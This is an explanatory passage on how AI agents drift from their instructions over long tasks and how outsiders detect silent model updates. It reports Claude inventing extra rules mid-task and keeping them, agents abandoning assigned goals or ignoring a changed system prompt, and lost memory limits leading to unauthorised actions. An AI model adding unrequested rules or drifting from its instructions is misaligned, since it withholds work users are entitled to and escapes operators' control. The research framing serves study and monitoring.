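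Some users still suspected that Claude was sabotaging long machine-learning projects. Anthropic denied this in November and attributed part of the trouble to what it called excess caution, which it had seen in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its internal work. Infobae explains that during a long task, Claude may make up extra rules and keep following them after they have stopped being useful. Until a later model fixes this, Anthropic recommends asking Claude to review its rules and drop those it no longer needs. Unlike the faults of 2025 and early 2026, this one can develop within a single session, without anyone changing the model, the servers or the instructions.

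## Agents that lose their goal during a long task

After a few hundred steps, most of an agent's context can be its own earlier work. If the agent bends a rule at step 40, it reads the result at step 41 as an example of how to do the task. This feedback loop occurs within one session and needs no retraining. Goal drift differs from the build-up of failed steps described earlier, because every step can succeed while the agent pursues the wrong goal.

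A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history approaches that limit, the software around the model usually prompts it to write a summary, deletes the history and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. OpenAI's Codex, for example, prompts the model for a "handoff summary for another LLM", according to *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026). The next compaction works on text that already contains the previous summary, so it can only discard more, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. Some agents also keep a memory, a set of notes that the model rewrites over time and rereads in later sessions.

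### The stock-trading experiments

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made each agent the portfolio manager of a fictional fund called Apex Capital. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received news and growth forecasts, usually had money to invest, and could buy or sell stocks. The system prompt told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The fastest-growing companies were also the heavy emitters, so the agent couldn't achieve both goals. The competing goal was the one the system prompt left out.

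In some runs, the researchers applied adversarial pressure, mainly through emails and news articles that favoured the competing goal. For example, a pension fund might complain that green investing was costing its retirees money. The messages never included an instruction to change goals, but once the agent had strayed, it received articles praising the new direction.

Other runs used goal switching. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then immediately switch to its real goal of minimising emissions. The agent had to check the fund's size itself. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters that followed.

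Two scores measure drift, each from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The action score is the drop in the share of available money the agent invests in line with its assigned goal, compared with a baseline run without pressure. If the share is 80% in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. The inaction score measures how much of the final portfolio still consists of stocks the agent should have sold, again compared with the baseline. Results better than the baseline count as zero, so random variation alone can produce a small positive average.

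Under pressure alone, all four models drifted over 30 quarters if the system prompt only stated the goal. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had action scores above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was low emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" and to ignore the other completely, removed nearly all the drift.

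The scores for the weaker prompt probably overstate the effect of pressure, because the baseline runs used the stronger prompt and the comparison therefore includes the effect of the weaker wording. An agent told only to maximise a fund's profits might also reasonably consider the risk of a pollution scandal, so some of this "drift" may be a defensible reading of a vague instruction.

The goal-switching runs always used strong wording, but three of the four models still drifted substantially. GPT-4o mini did so after a profit phase of only 16 quarters, even without pressure. Its history was about 15,000 tokens long, less than an eighth of its context window. Without pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku put its new money into the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell its old stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's action score stayed at zero in all 240 runs, including those with a profit phase of 64 quarters,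 or about 86,000 tokens. The model showed only slight drift through inaction under the hardest conditions.

Drift increased with the length of the profit phase, but part of the increase in the inaction score may occur only because an agent buys more of the wrong stocks during a longer phase. Suppose an agent invests the same amount every quarter and never sells, and its stocks don't change in value. After a profit phase of 2 quarters and ten more quarters of correct purchases, the wrong stocks make up 2/12 of its portfolio, or 17%. After a profit phase of 64 quarters and the same ten quarters of correct purchases, they make up 64/74, or 86%. An agent that is equally reluctant to sell in both cases therefore gets a much higher score after the longer phase.

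Another test shows that the agents' history affects drift. Arike and colleagues deleted the history at the end of the profit phase but kept the agents' portfolios and system prompts. The length of the phase then made no significant difference to the drift scores, even though the agents still had the same stocks to sell.

### Why the history matters

Agents may drift because the original instruction loses influence as more text separates it from the current step. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The agents drifted much less than they had with the real history, so distance alone explains little of the drift. Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception and still failed to sell.

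The researchers think agents mainly imitate their own past behaviour. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, drift scores rose with the number of nonsense replies. The models that had drifted most in the original experiment also tended to do worst in this test. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent that answers in gibberish has lost more than its goal, so the test shows that earlier replies influence later ones, but not how one sensible goal replaces another.

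Agents imitating their own past actions would explain why strong wording worked under pressure but not after goal switching. An agent that starts out making the right trades can resist pressure by repeating them, but after a long profit phase it has to do the opposite of nearly everything it has done so far.

The direction of drift may depend on the values a model learned in training. Arike and colleagues found that agents responded more to messages about helping people, such as pensioners, than to blunt demands. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes a similar pattern in three models. The coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon either value. Violations tended to become more common as the context grew, particularly when the code contained repeated comments opposing the instruction.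 A model's trained preferences could push small departures in the same direction, which would make them add up more easily.

### Newer models and inherited histories

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading experiment with newer models. They scored the state of the portfolio at each step, so an agent that corrected its course could return to a drift score of zero. They also strengthened the system prompt by stating that money already invested counted towards the budget the agent had to use. When the goal was profit and the pressure lasted 30 quarters, only GPT-4o mini drifted, and all the newer models stayed at or very close to zero.

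Newer models did much worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues chose a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted under pressure, then had each newer model continue it for ten quarters. In two further tests, the newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had pursued low emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then spent another ten in the phase where it should have pursued profit. The table shows which models consistently followed the assigned goal or returned to it within ten quarters.

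| Model | Own history, under pressure | Inherited history, under pressure | Inherited 16-quarter switch | Inherited 32-quarter switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Yes | No | No | No |
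| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Yes | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | No | No | No |

A "No" can mean different things. In the pressure test, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model generally adopted GPT-4o mini's direction and drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude with reasoning usually seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to pursue it. In the 32-quarter test, most models bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. As in the earlier experiment, a longer history leaves more to sell, which can raise the score even if the model's behaviour doesn't change.

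Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would respond to a new instruction after building up their own history. After 15 quarters, they changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions without announcing it. The standard Claude model and Qwen3-235B consistently kept seeking profit, while the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Claude with reasoning usually switched too, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" Operators therefore can't assume that an agent will act on a change to its system prompt during a long task.

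Short tests of whether a model follows its system prompt are a poor substitute for long ones. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was one of the models most prone to inherited drift.

Most models varied a lot between the ten runs of each test, even though those runs all continued the same history. The runs differed in the available stocks, the pressure messages and the randomness of the model's answers. Because they shared one history, they can't show how much the results depend on the particular history a model inherits. The earlier experiment has the same weakness, since the 20 runs for each model and phase length all began with the same profit phase. Menon and colleagues also ran their tests over about six weeks, mostly under model names without a version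 date, so a provider's update could have added to the variation.

They then tried a hospital emergency department, running each test five times. The system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they were. Reports of deaths and warnings of prosecution put pressure on the agent, and critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. The drift score was the number of pairs in the wrong order divided by the greatest possible number. With three insured and two uninsured patients, six pairs can be in the wrong order, so three mistakes give a score of 0.5.

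Most of the newer models again resisted pressure, though the standard Gemini model and Claude with reasoning drifted. Inheriting GPT-4o mini's history did less harm here than in the trading simulation. In the pressure test, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably, and after goal switching only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. The queue also has no equivalent of a large inherited portfolio, because patients leave and the agent can reorder those who remain.

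A low drift score in this experiment means that the agent kept putting insured patients ahead of dying ones. Most people would probably prefer an agent that drifted from this instruction. The score measures how consistently the agent follows its instruction, regardless of whether the instruction is good.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

The trading agents drifted while their instructions were still in the context, but compaction can remove the instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues studied this with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program using only its documentation and a copy they could run. They were not allowed to copy the original, base their version on it or use the internet. These three rules appeared only in the first message, so they stayed in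 the context after compaction only if the summary restated them.

On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The loss continued throughout the run, but the first compaction removed about as many rules as the next nine combined. If each compaction had dropped a third of the remaining rules, less than 2% would have survived all ten. A rule that survives the first compaction therefore seems fairly likely to survive the next. But the test covered only two programs, and runs with ten compactions may differ from shorter ones in other ways.

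The loss barely showed in the agents' scores. Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They could reread their work from saved files, while the rules existed only in the context. A benchmark that scores only the finished work could easily miss this kind of drift. GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to the timing of compaction. On a benchmark that involves reproducing research papers, it scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later.

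In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. Losing a rule doesn't always lead an agent to break it, because many agents would never have done the forbidden thing anyway. But if compaction drops "don't touch the database", the user is relying on the agent's default behavior.

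### Memories that change with each rewrite

A summary can also keep a fact but distort it. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, imagine a user who says they like mildly spicy food. The agent first shortens this in its memory to "likes spicy food", then changes it to "loves very spicy food", and ends up recommending extremely hot ghost pepper wings. Each rewrite looks like a small change from the one before, as with a rolling baseline.

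One proposed remedy is to keep an unaltered log of what the user said and periodically correct the agent's memory against it. If each rewrite of the memory adds an error of at most *ε*, the total error after *T* rewrites is at most *Tε*. Correcting the memory every *N* rewrites limits the error to about *Nε*, plus whatever the correction misses. With 200 rewrites and a correction after every ten, the limit falls from 200*ε* to about 10*ε*.

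This is a worst-case calculation, and the paper reports no experiments. Errors in random directions would partly cancel out, so the danger depends on whether summaries tend to exaggerate, as in the spicy food example. The proof also assumes that the correction works, which may be the hardest part. A system that is too strict could reject a legitimate change, such as a user's new address.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of a related problem, in which rewritten memories kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. For example, permission to issue refunds this week might become permission to issue refunds at any time. Memories lost these limits in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The problem is therefore widespread, but this count does not measure how often it occurs in any one system. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated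 the resulting unauthorised actions.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that when facts later reversed, agents whose memory only added new entries did worse than agents with no memory. Removing contradicted entries kept the agents accurate. An unaltered log may therefore be useful for checking an agent's memory but a poor basis for its actions.

### Simulated figures in *Agent Drift*

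*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much larger effects for groups of agents that work together. Drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems complete 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

Rath produced these numbers by simulating 847 workflows based on the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, not by running agents, and calls them projections. The paper's limitations section is confusing because it describes the data as coming from "enterprise applications in financial services" and mentions observation windows of up to 18 months, but the methods section makes clear that the workflows and their timeframes were simulated.

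The paper doesn't give the rules that made its simulated agents drift, so readers can't check how the results follow from its assumptions. The very small *p*-values add little, since simulating more workflows can make them smaller. Part of the result is also circular, because Rath classifies systems as drifting or stable with an index that includes how often people had to intervene, then reports that drifting systems needed about three times as many interventions. The figures are best treated as a hypothesis about how agents might behave, although other papers, including the one by Lam and colleagues, already cite the work in their accounts of drift.

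Vending-Bench, which has models run a simulated vending-machine business, shows a less regular pattern. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, some of which exceeded 20 million tokens. But every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear link to how full the context window was. Averaging across many runs can make such collapses look like gradual drift. If each run has a small chance of collapsing at every step, average performance declines smoothly even though no single agent's does.

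### Reminders and other remedies

Reminding an agent of its goal has had mixed results. Menon and colleagues found that adding one sentence about reallocating existing investments took GPT-5 mini from partial to consistent recovery, but most other models improved slightly or not at all. In one of the earlier experiments, asking GPT-4o to state its goal led it to notice high-emission stocks that it should have sold. Claude 3.5 Haiku recalled its instructions in detail but still said it was in "pure performance maximization mode".

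A reminder should help most when the agent has lost the instruction. It may help less when the agent remembers its goal but keeps acting as it did before, like the newer models that named the right goal but didn't sell. Neither group of researchers compared regular reminders with none. Since deleting the history removed the effect of a long profit phase, restarting the agent with its original instructions and the current state of its work might be better. The agent would then lose its record of why it made earlier decisions, as happened with the Claude Code caching bug.

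The most direct way to preserve a user's constraints through compaction is to extract them separately and keep them in the context. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test in which ordinary summaries kept only 17% of user constraints on average, while this method preserved most of them. Salle and colleagues note that the test mostly used open models with smaller context windows and simulated the compaction, so the 17% may not apply to the best current agents.

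Saving the full history to a file, rather than relying on a summary, didn't improve task scores in tests by Salle and colleagues, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agent still has to read the file and use it well. Discarding reasoning before writing the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but had no such effect on Claude Opus 4.6, so a developer who changes models needs to retest the compaction method.

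Training may also help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training to address this kept a model aligned for longer.

Another approach is to have a second model supervise the agent. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes training such a supervisor to detect and correct drift during the task, since a check at the end may come after hours of wasted work. This is difficult because each action can look plausible by itself. A supervisor that compares each action only with the previous one would miss gradual drift, as a rolling baseline does, so it needs to compare actions with the original instruction.

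## What outsiders can learn about models that change without notice

An operator can log every step its agent takes, but the model behind the agent usually runs on another company's computers. When users complained about Claude, Anthropic's engineers could inspect the servers, the code and the settings. Outsiders mostly have only the model's answers, and have to work out from them whether the model changed, their own software changed, or they got worse answers by chance.

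### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They used OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software calls a model. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, close to zero. Both versions of each model got the same questions on eight tasks, including these four:

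| Share of questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| "Happy number" puzzles, correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Code that passed its tests as submitted | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |

GPT-4 also became much less likely to give opinions, answering 97.6% of opinion-poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June. Its accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version must have corrected some old mistakes while making new ones.

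Some of these differences could have been random, so Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of the poll questions in June than in March. Across two runs of the same version, the March model gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions and the June model to 7.0%, too little to explain the 27% difference.

### Lost ability or changed behaviour

The first version of the study drew attention for its finding, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising primes had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had tested only primes. The correct answer to all 500 questions was yes, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% and one that always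 answered no would have scored 0%.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed. Even when the March version of GPT-4 wrote out its working, it listed the possible factors and then called the number prime without dividing by any of them.

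Their other objection was that Chen and colleagues had counted programs from the June version of GPT-4 as failures without checking whether the code itself was correct. That version had wrapped its programs in formatting marks that display code neatly in a chat window but stop it from running.

Both objections led to a useful distinction between what a model can do and what it does in response to a particular prompt. Developers regularly repeat the fine-tuning, which can bring out an ability or suppress it, but not the costly first stage of training, where a model gets most of its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected GPT-4's behaviour to change a lot and its abilities very little. They found no evidence in the study of lost ability. (They didn't show that GPT-4 had lost none, which would be much harder.)

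Chen and colleagues answered part of this criticism in a revised version of their paper, which supplies the figures in the table. With the formatting marks removed, the share of GPT-4's programs that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so its code had improved. They also added 500 composite numbers to the primes, and GPT-4's March version still did much better than its June version.

That result is harder to explain as pure guessing. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, an overall score of 84% means it got about 70% of the composites right. But Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 67% of composites are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had used only products of two primes, with no factor below 30. The March version may have been able to spot easy composites and not much else.

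The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, usually in a single word, although it was prompted to think step by step. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the gap therefore arose because the June version no longer wrote out its working, which looks more like a change in behaviour than a lost ability.

Formatting could also make the older version look worse. When GPT-4 answered questions through a program that looked up facts on Wikipedia, its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer but written it in a form the program couldn't read. In another test, the share of answers that followed an instruction to put "yes" or "no" in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, because the June version wrote the words with a capital letter.

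A developer can fix a formatting problem with a line of code, while a lost ability may require a different model. But until someone finds the formatting problem, it breaks the customer's product just as much as a lost ability would.

### Names that stay the same while the model changes

Companies that call a model through an API choose it by name. An alias, such as "gpt-5", is a general name that the provider can point at a newer version at any time. A dated snapshot, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", is supposed to stay fixed until the provider withdraws it. An alias saves customers the work of switching versions, but the model can change unexpectedly.

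Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots. Their results show how switching from one to the other would have affected a customer, not that either snapshot changed. Later papers sometimes overlook this distinction. Chishti and colleagues, for instance, say the drop in working code happened "without any version change".

The model behind an alias can change many times. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Someone who tested "deepseek-chat" in the first month might have learned very little about the model offered under that name in the last.

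Snapshots are safer, but providers don't fully guarantee that they will stay the same. Facchini examined the documentation and contracts of five model providers and one hosting company in October 2026. Only Anthropic promised without qualification that a pinned version would stay the same, and its promise didn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI said in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can change the same model's output. Google still accepted requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" but redirected them to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

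No contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral both had a policy of giving six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but each gave only three months' notice for the model Facchini was studying.

Facchini also tested whether a snapshot of GPT-4.1 had stayed the same. He or she gave the model a pitch for a start-up and a profile of its founder, and asked how much to invest. The founders differed only in their names, pronouns and universities. Facchini sent 5,400 requests in September 2025 and the same requests a year later. Founders from elite universities received more money both times, but the advantage shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Five weeks after the second test it was 0.38.

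The nine effects that Facchini measured differed significantly between the two years when tested together (*p* = 0.005). No single effect did in the stricter analysis, which allowed for differences between founders' names and for the number of tests. The software also didn't record which model answered in 2025. The results are decent evidence that something behind the model's name had changed, but they can't show whether OpenAI altered the weights or only the way it ran them.

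### What companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it materially affects users and the company doesn't disclose it. They scored nine model developers on 29 questions, such as whether each company dates its versions and documents changes in behaviour. The average was 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI had the most with 23 and Meta the fewest with 8. (Cohere's 22 points were a slightly higher share of its possible total than OpenAI's 23, because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it.)

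All nine developers offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias pointed to. Eight kept public release notes. The notes covered launches and price changes far better than changes to existing models, which only three or four companies documented (the paper gives both figures). None of the seven developers with a comparable chatbot disclosed which snapshot ran it, so a researcher who tests a model through the API can't be sure it is the one the public uses.

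Safety reports have the same weakness. Seven developers published numerical results from safety tests, but no outsider could confirm that the model customers used was the one in the report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, the source of the sycophancy scores discussed earlier, uses the names "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't tie either to a dated snapshot. Anthropic came closest to making this check possible, since its recent reports name a fixed version, but some of its results on dangerous capabilities came from other internal versions.

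Stronger guarantees are possible. Replicate, one of seven hosting companies in the study, identifies each version by a hash, a string of characters calculated from its contents. If anyone alters the contents, the hash changes.

Independent tests could fill some of the gaps, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. Cohere, which has one of the two best disclosure scores, has the most explicit ban.

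The scorecard measures disclosure, so a company with a low score may still change its models less often than one with a high score. One person scored the companies, mostly from public documents. A second author checked the evidence for each score but didn't score them independently.

### Detecting a change from answers and probabilities

When a company discloses little, outsiders can try to detect a change statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a test in which an auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to the service under test, then checks whether answers from different sources are less alike than answers from the same source. One version of the test, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, measures similarity by counting the positions where two answers have different characters or tokens.

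The basic calculation adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If answers from the same source have an average similarity of 0.60 and answers from different sources have an average of 0.55, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. If both sources run the same model, the result should differ from zero only because of random variation.

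This method needs only answers, so it works with any service. *DiFR* also describes a related test, which takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a copy of the model on the auditor's own computers. It uses the copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among the copy's. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that cluster at one end suggest a difference. Because the auditor needs a copy of the model, the test doesn't work for models whose developers keep the weights private. For those, the only reference is usually a set of answers saved earlier.

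Some services report how likely the model was to choose each of several next tokens, and these probabilities can reveal much smaller changes than the replies can. Suppose an update raises the chance that a model begins its reply with "Yes" from 60% to 62%. Someone who sees only the replies would need roughly 9,300 from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Someone who sees the probabilities could detect it from a few requests, as long as the reported values don't fluctuate too much.

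*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tests this idea on models altered by fine-tuning, by adding random noise or by removing some of their weights. The log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, but simple statistics were enough to correct for that. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning at a fraction of the cost of two other methods. Outsiders rarely check whether pinned versions stay fixed. They could use this method to do so, though only some services report log probabilities.

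A test this sensitive will also detect changes that no user would notice. It can show that a model has changed, but finding out whether its answers got worse requires testing the behaviour that matters.

### Behaviour measured on only a few dates

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two recent studies of behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an alias that OpenAI could point to a different model. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. Naser compared moral values across editions of 14 models, but these were public releases, so the comparison is less relevant to silent updates.

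The reversal is worrying because people use ChatGPT for long, personal conversations. But its importance depends on the size of the change, since a shift of only four points turns a balance of 52 to 48 into 48 to 52. *A Calibrated Instrument* also points out that neither study states how small a change its measurements could reliably detect.

Long conversations are hard to summarise in one number. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots through their public interfaces, found about three times as much negative behaviour per turn in ChatGPT-4o as in ChatGPT-5, after weighting for severity. The two were about equally likely to refer users to help, but at different times. ChatGPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn, then less and less often, while ChatGPT-5 started at a low rate and peaked near the end. A tester who stopped after a few turns would have concluded that ChatGPT-4o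 was more likely to refer users to help.

Tests on only two dates can also miss changes in between. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT over several months. On a scale from 0 to 100, its score for recognising emotions in text rose from 24.9 in June to 28.9 in July, then fell to 25.1 in September. Tests in June and September alone would have shown almost no change.

*ChatLog* found that ChatGPT's scores shifted mainly between March and April and between June and July, and suggests that the model was stable in April and May. Its score on a reading test fell from 58.1 in March to 48.2 in April. This pattern looks more like a few separate updates than a steady decline.

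### Eight results of exactly zero

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) makes the boldest recent claim about a snapshot, that a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024 changed so much between May and June 2026 that an experiment gave the opposite result. Liu writes that the "only plausible explanation is a silent model update".

In the experiment, an agent learned which of 11 prompting strategies to use, such as working step by step or drawing analogies. In each round it picked a strategy at random, with higher-weighted strategies more likely to be picked. A DeepSeek model answered a question twice, once using this strategy and once using a standard one, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. A win raised the strategy's weight and a loss lowered it.

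Liu tested whether training on one kind of task affects what the agent later learns on another. Liu measured the effect as the distance between the weights the agent learns with and without the earlier training, divided by the size of the weights learned without it. In May, this averaged 1.18 over eight runs, with a range of 0.74 to 1.74. In June, it was exactly zero in all eight runs.

A result of exactly zero is strange for a process this random, because it requires the agent to end up with identical weights whether or not it had the earlier training. If GPT-4o's preferences had merely changed, its verdicts would still have altered the weights. Even random verdicts do that, as Liu's comparison with a random judge shows.

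A fault in the test software would explain the zeros more easily. If the program never updates the weights, they all stay at their starting values and the measure is exactly zero. This could happen if the requests to GPT-4o failed, the replies came back empty, or the program couldn't read the verdicts. Liu also reached GPT-4o through an intermediary service called api2d, so the fault could have been there.

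Several of Liu's other results point the same way:

- In a separate test with GPT-4o, all the strategies ended with equal weights and the accuracy was zero. Liu excluded that result as a "data artifact".
- The measure was also exactly zero in 83% of 30 runs with a Qwen model as the judge and in 97% of 30 runs in which DeepSeek judged its own answers. An update by OpenAI can't explain those.
- On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same GPT-4o snapshot through another service, DMXAPI. The strong effect was back, and none of the ten runs gave zero.

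If OpenAI had updated the snapshot, the change would have had to be undone within weeks or affect only one route to the model. The repeat supports the May result, and Liu treats it as confirmation that the original effect was real, but it also makes the June result look more like a temporary fault. The *p*-value (below 0.0001) shows only that the two batches differ, as they also would if a program were broken.

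A silent update could still have contributed. If GPT-4o had begun to format its verdicts differently, the program might have been unable to read them, much as formatting marks broke GPT-4's code in 2023. GPT-4o's raw replies from June, or a count of how often the weights changed, would probably resolve the question. Without such evidence, a fault in the test setup seems more likely.

### How much an unchanged model varies

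Models' answers also vary when nobody changes the models. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, or about seven in 30 runs, and 9% for a Llama model, or about three in 30. Llama ran on a local computer with fixed weights, so no provider could have changed it.

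Many of those differences were probably harmless, because Nicholson counted any change of wording as a new answer. Small changes to the prompt raised the figures to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, both models gave a new answer on nearly every run. A user who rephrases a question and gets a different reply therefore learns almost nothing about whether the model has changed.

Averages over thousands of requests can be unstable too. In Facchini's investment test, the advantage that GPT-5.6 Sol gave founders from elite universities halved within five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17 standard deviations. It had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run, so the drop may not reflect an update. Facchini treats the result as instability rather than drift.

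Evidence from a few runs is even less reliable. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, and suspected an unannounced change to the infrastructure. If Sonnet 4's code failed that test 10% of the time, chance alone would produce four clean runs followed by at least one failure in the next four about 23% of the time.

Luck alone will also convince many users that a model has got worse. Suppose a million people each give a model 20 tasks a day and it fails 10% of them. A typical user will see two failures a day, but about 43,000 people will see five or more. Some of them will believe the model has changed and complain, while people who had an unusually good day probably won't write about it.

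People's expectations change as well. Willison (2023) thought that complaints about GPT-4 were more likely to come from users noticing its flaws as the novelty wore off. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention this explanation, but add that a real change in behaviour can break a prompt that someone has spent weeks refining, even if the model is as capable as ever. The Claude faults of 2025 and 2026 show that users can be right, but the complaints alone couldn't establish that.

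A complaint that a model has changed is much stronger evidence if the user saved the original prompt and several old answers, and can run the prompt repeatedly on the current version. It also helps to know when the provider changed something. Willison suggested that the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here". Dated notes would at least let users check whether the problem began before or after an update.

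## How to detect a slow change statistically

Saved prompts and old answers can show that a model has changed. A developer who tests a model every week has far more data than most users but can still miss a decline if each week's drop is smaller than the normal variation in the results.

### Why ordinary alarms miss a slow decline

Suppose a company grades 1,000 of its chatbot's answers every week. The pass rate starts at 92% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a week. The measured rate also varies by chance, because the company grades only a sample. If the answers are independent, the standard error (the typical size of this chance variation) is √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 1,000), or 0.86 points, which is nearly nine times the weekly drop.

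Comparing each week with the one before is almost useless here. The difference between two weekly results has a standard error of 1.21 points (0.86 × √2), so an alarm set at three standard errors goes off only if the measured pass rate falls by at least 3.6 points in a week. The expected weekly fall is always 0.1 points. After a year the pass rate is down to 86.8%, but the comparison is no more likely to raise an alarm than it was at the start.

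A fixed baseline works better. If the alarm sounds when a result is three standard errors (2.6 points) below 92%, the drift reaches that limit in about week 26. But this rule tests each week's result separately, so it ignores useful recent history, a weakness noted in lecture slides from the University of the Aegean. In week 15, the expected loss is 1.5 points, or 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be bad luck. The average loss over all 15 weeks is only 0.8 points, but an average of 15 results has a much smaller standard error, 0.22 points. The average loss is therefore 3.6 standard errors, which is already strong evidence of a decline.

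### The CUSUM rule

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up this evidence as it arrives. The statistician E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954 and Hinkley studied it later, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025). Researchers on drift in machine learning usually call it the Page-Hinkley test. The rule for detecting a decline is:

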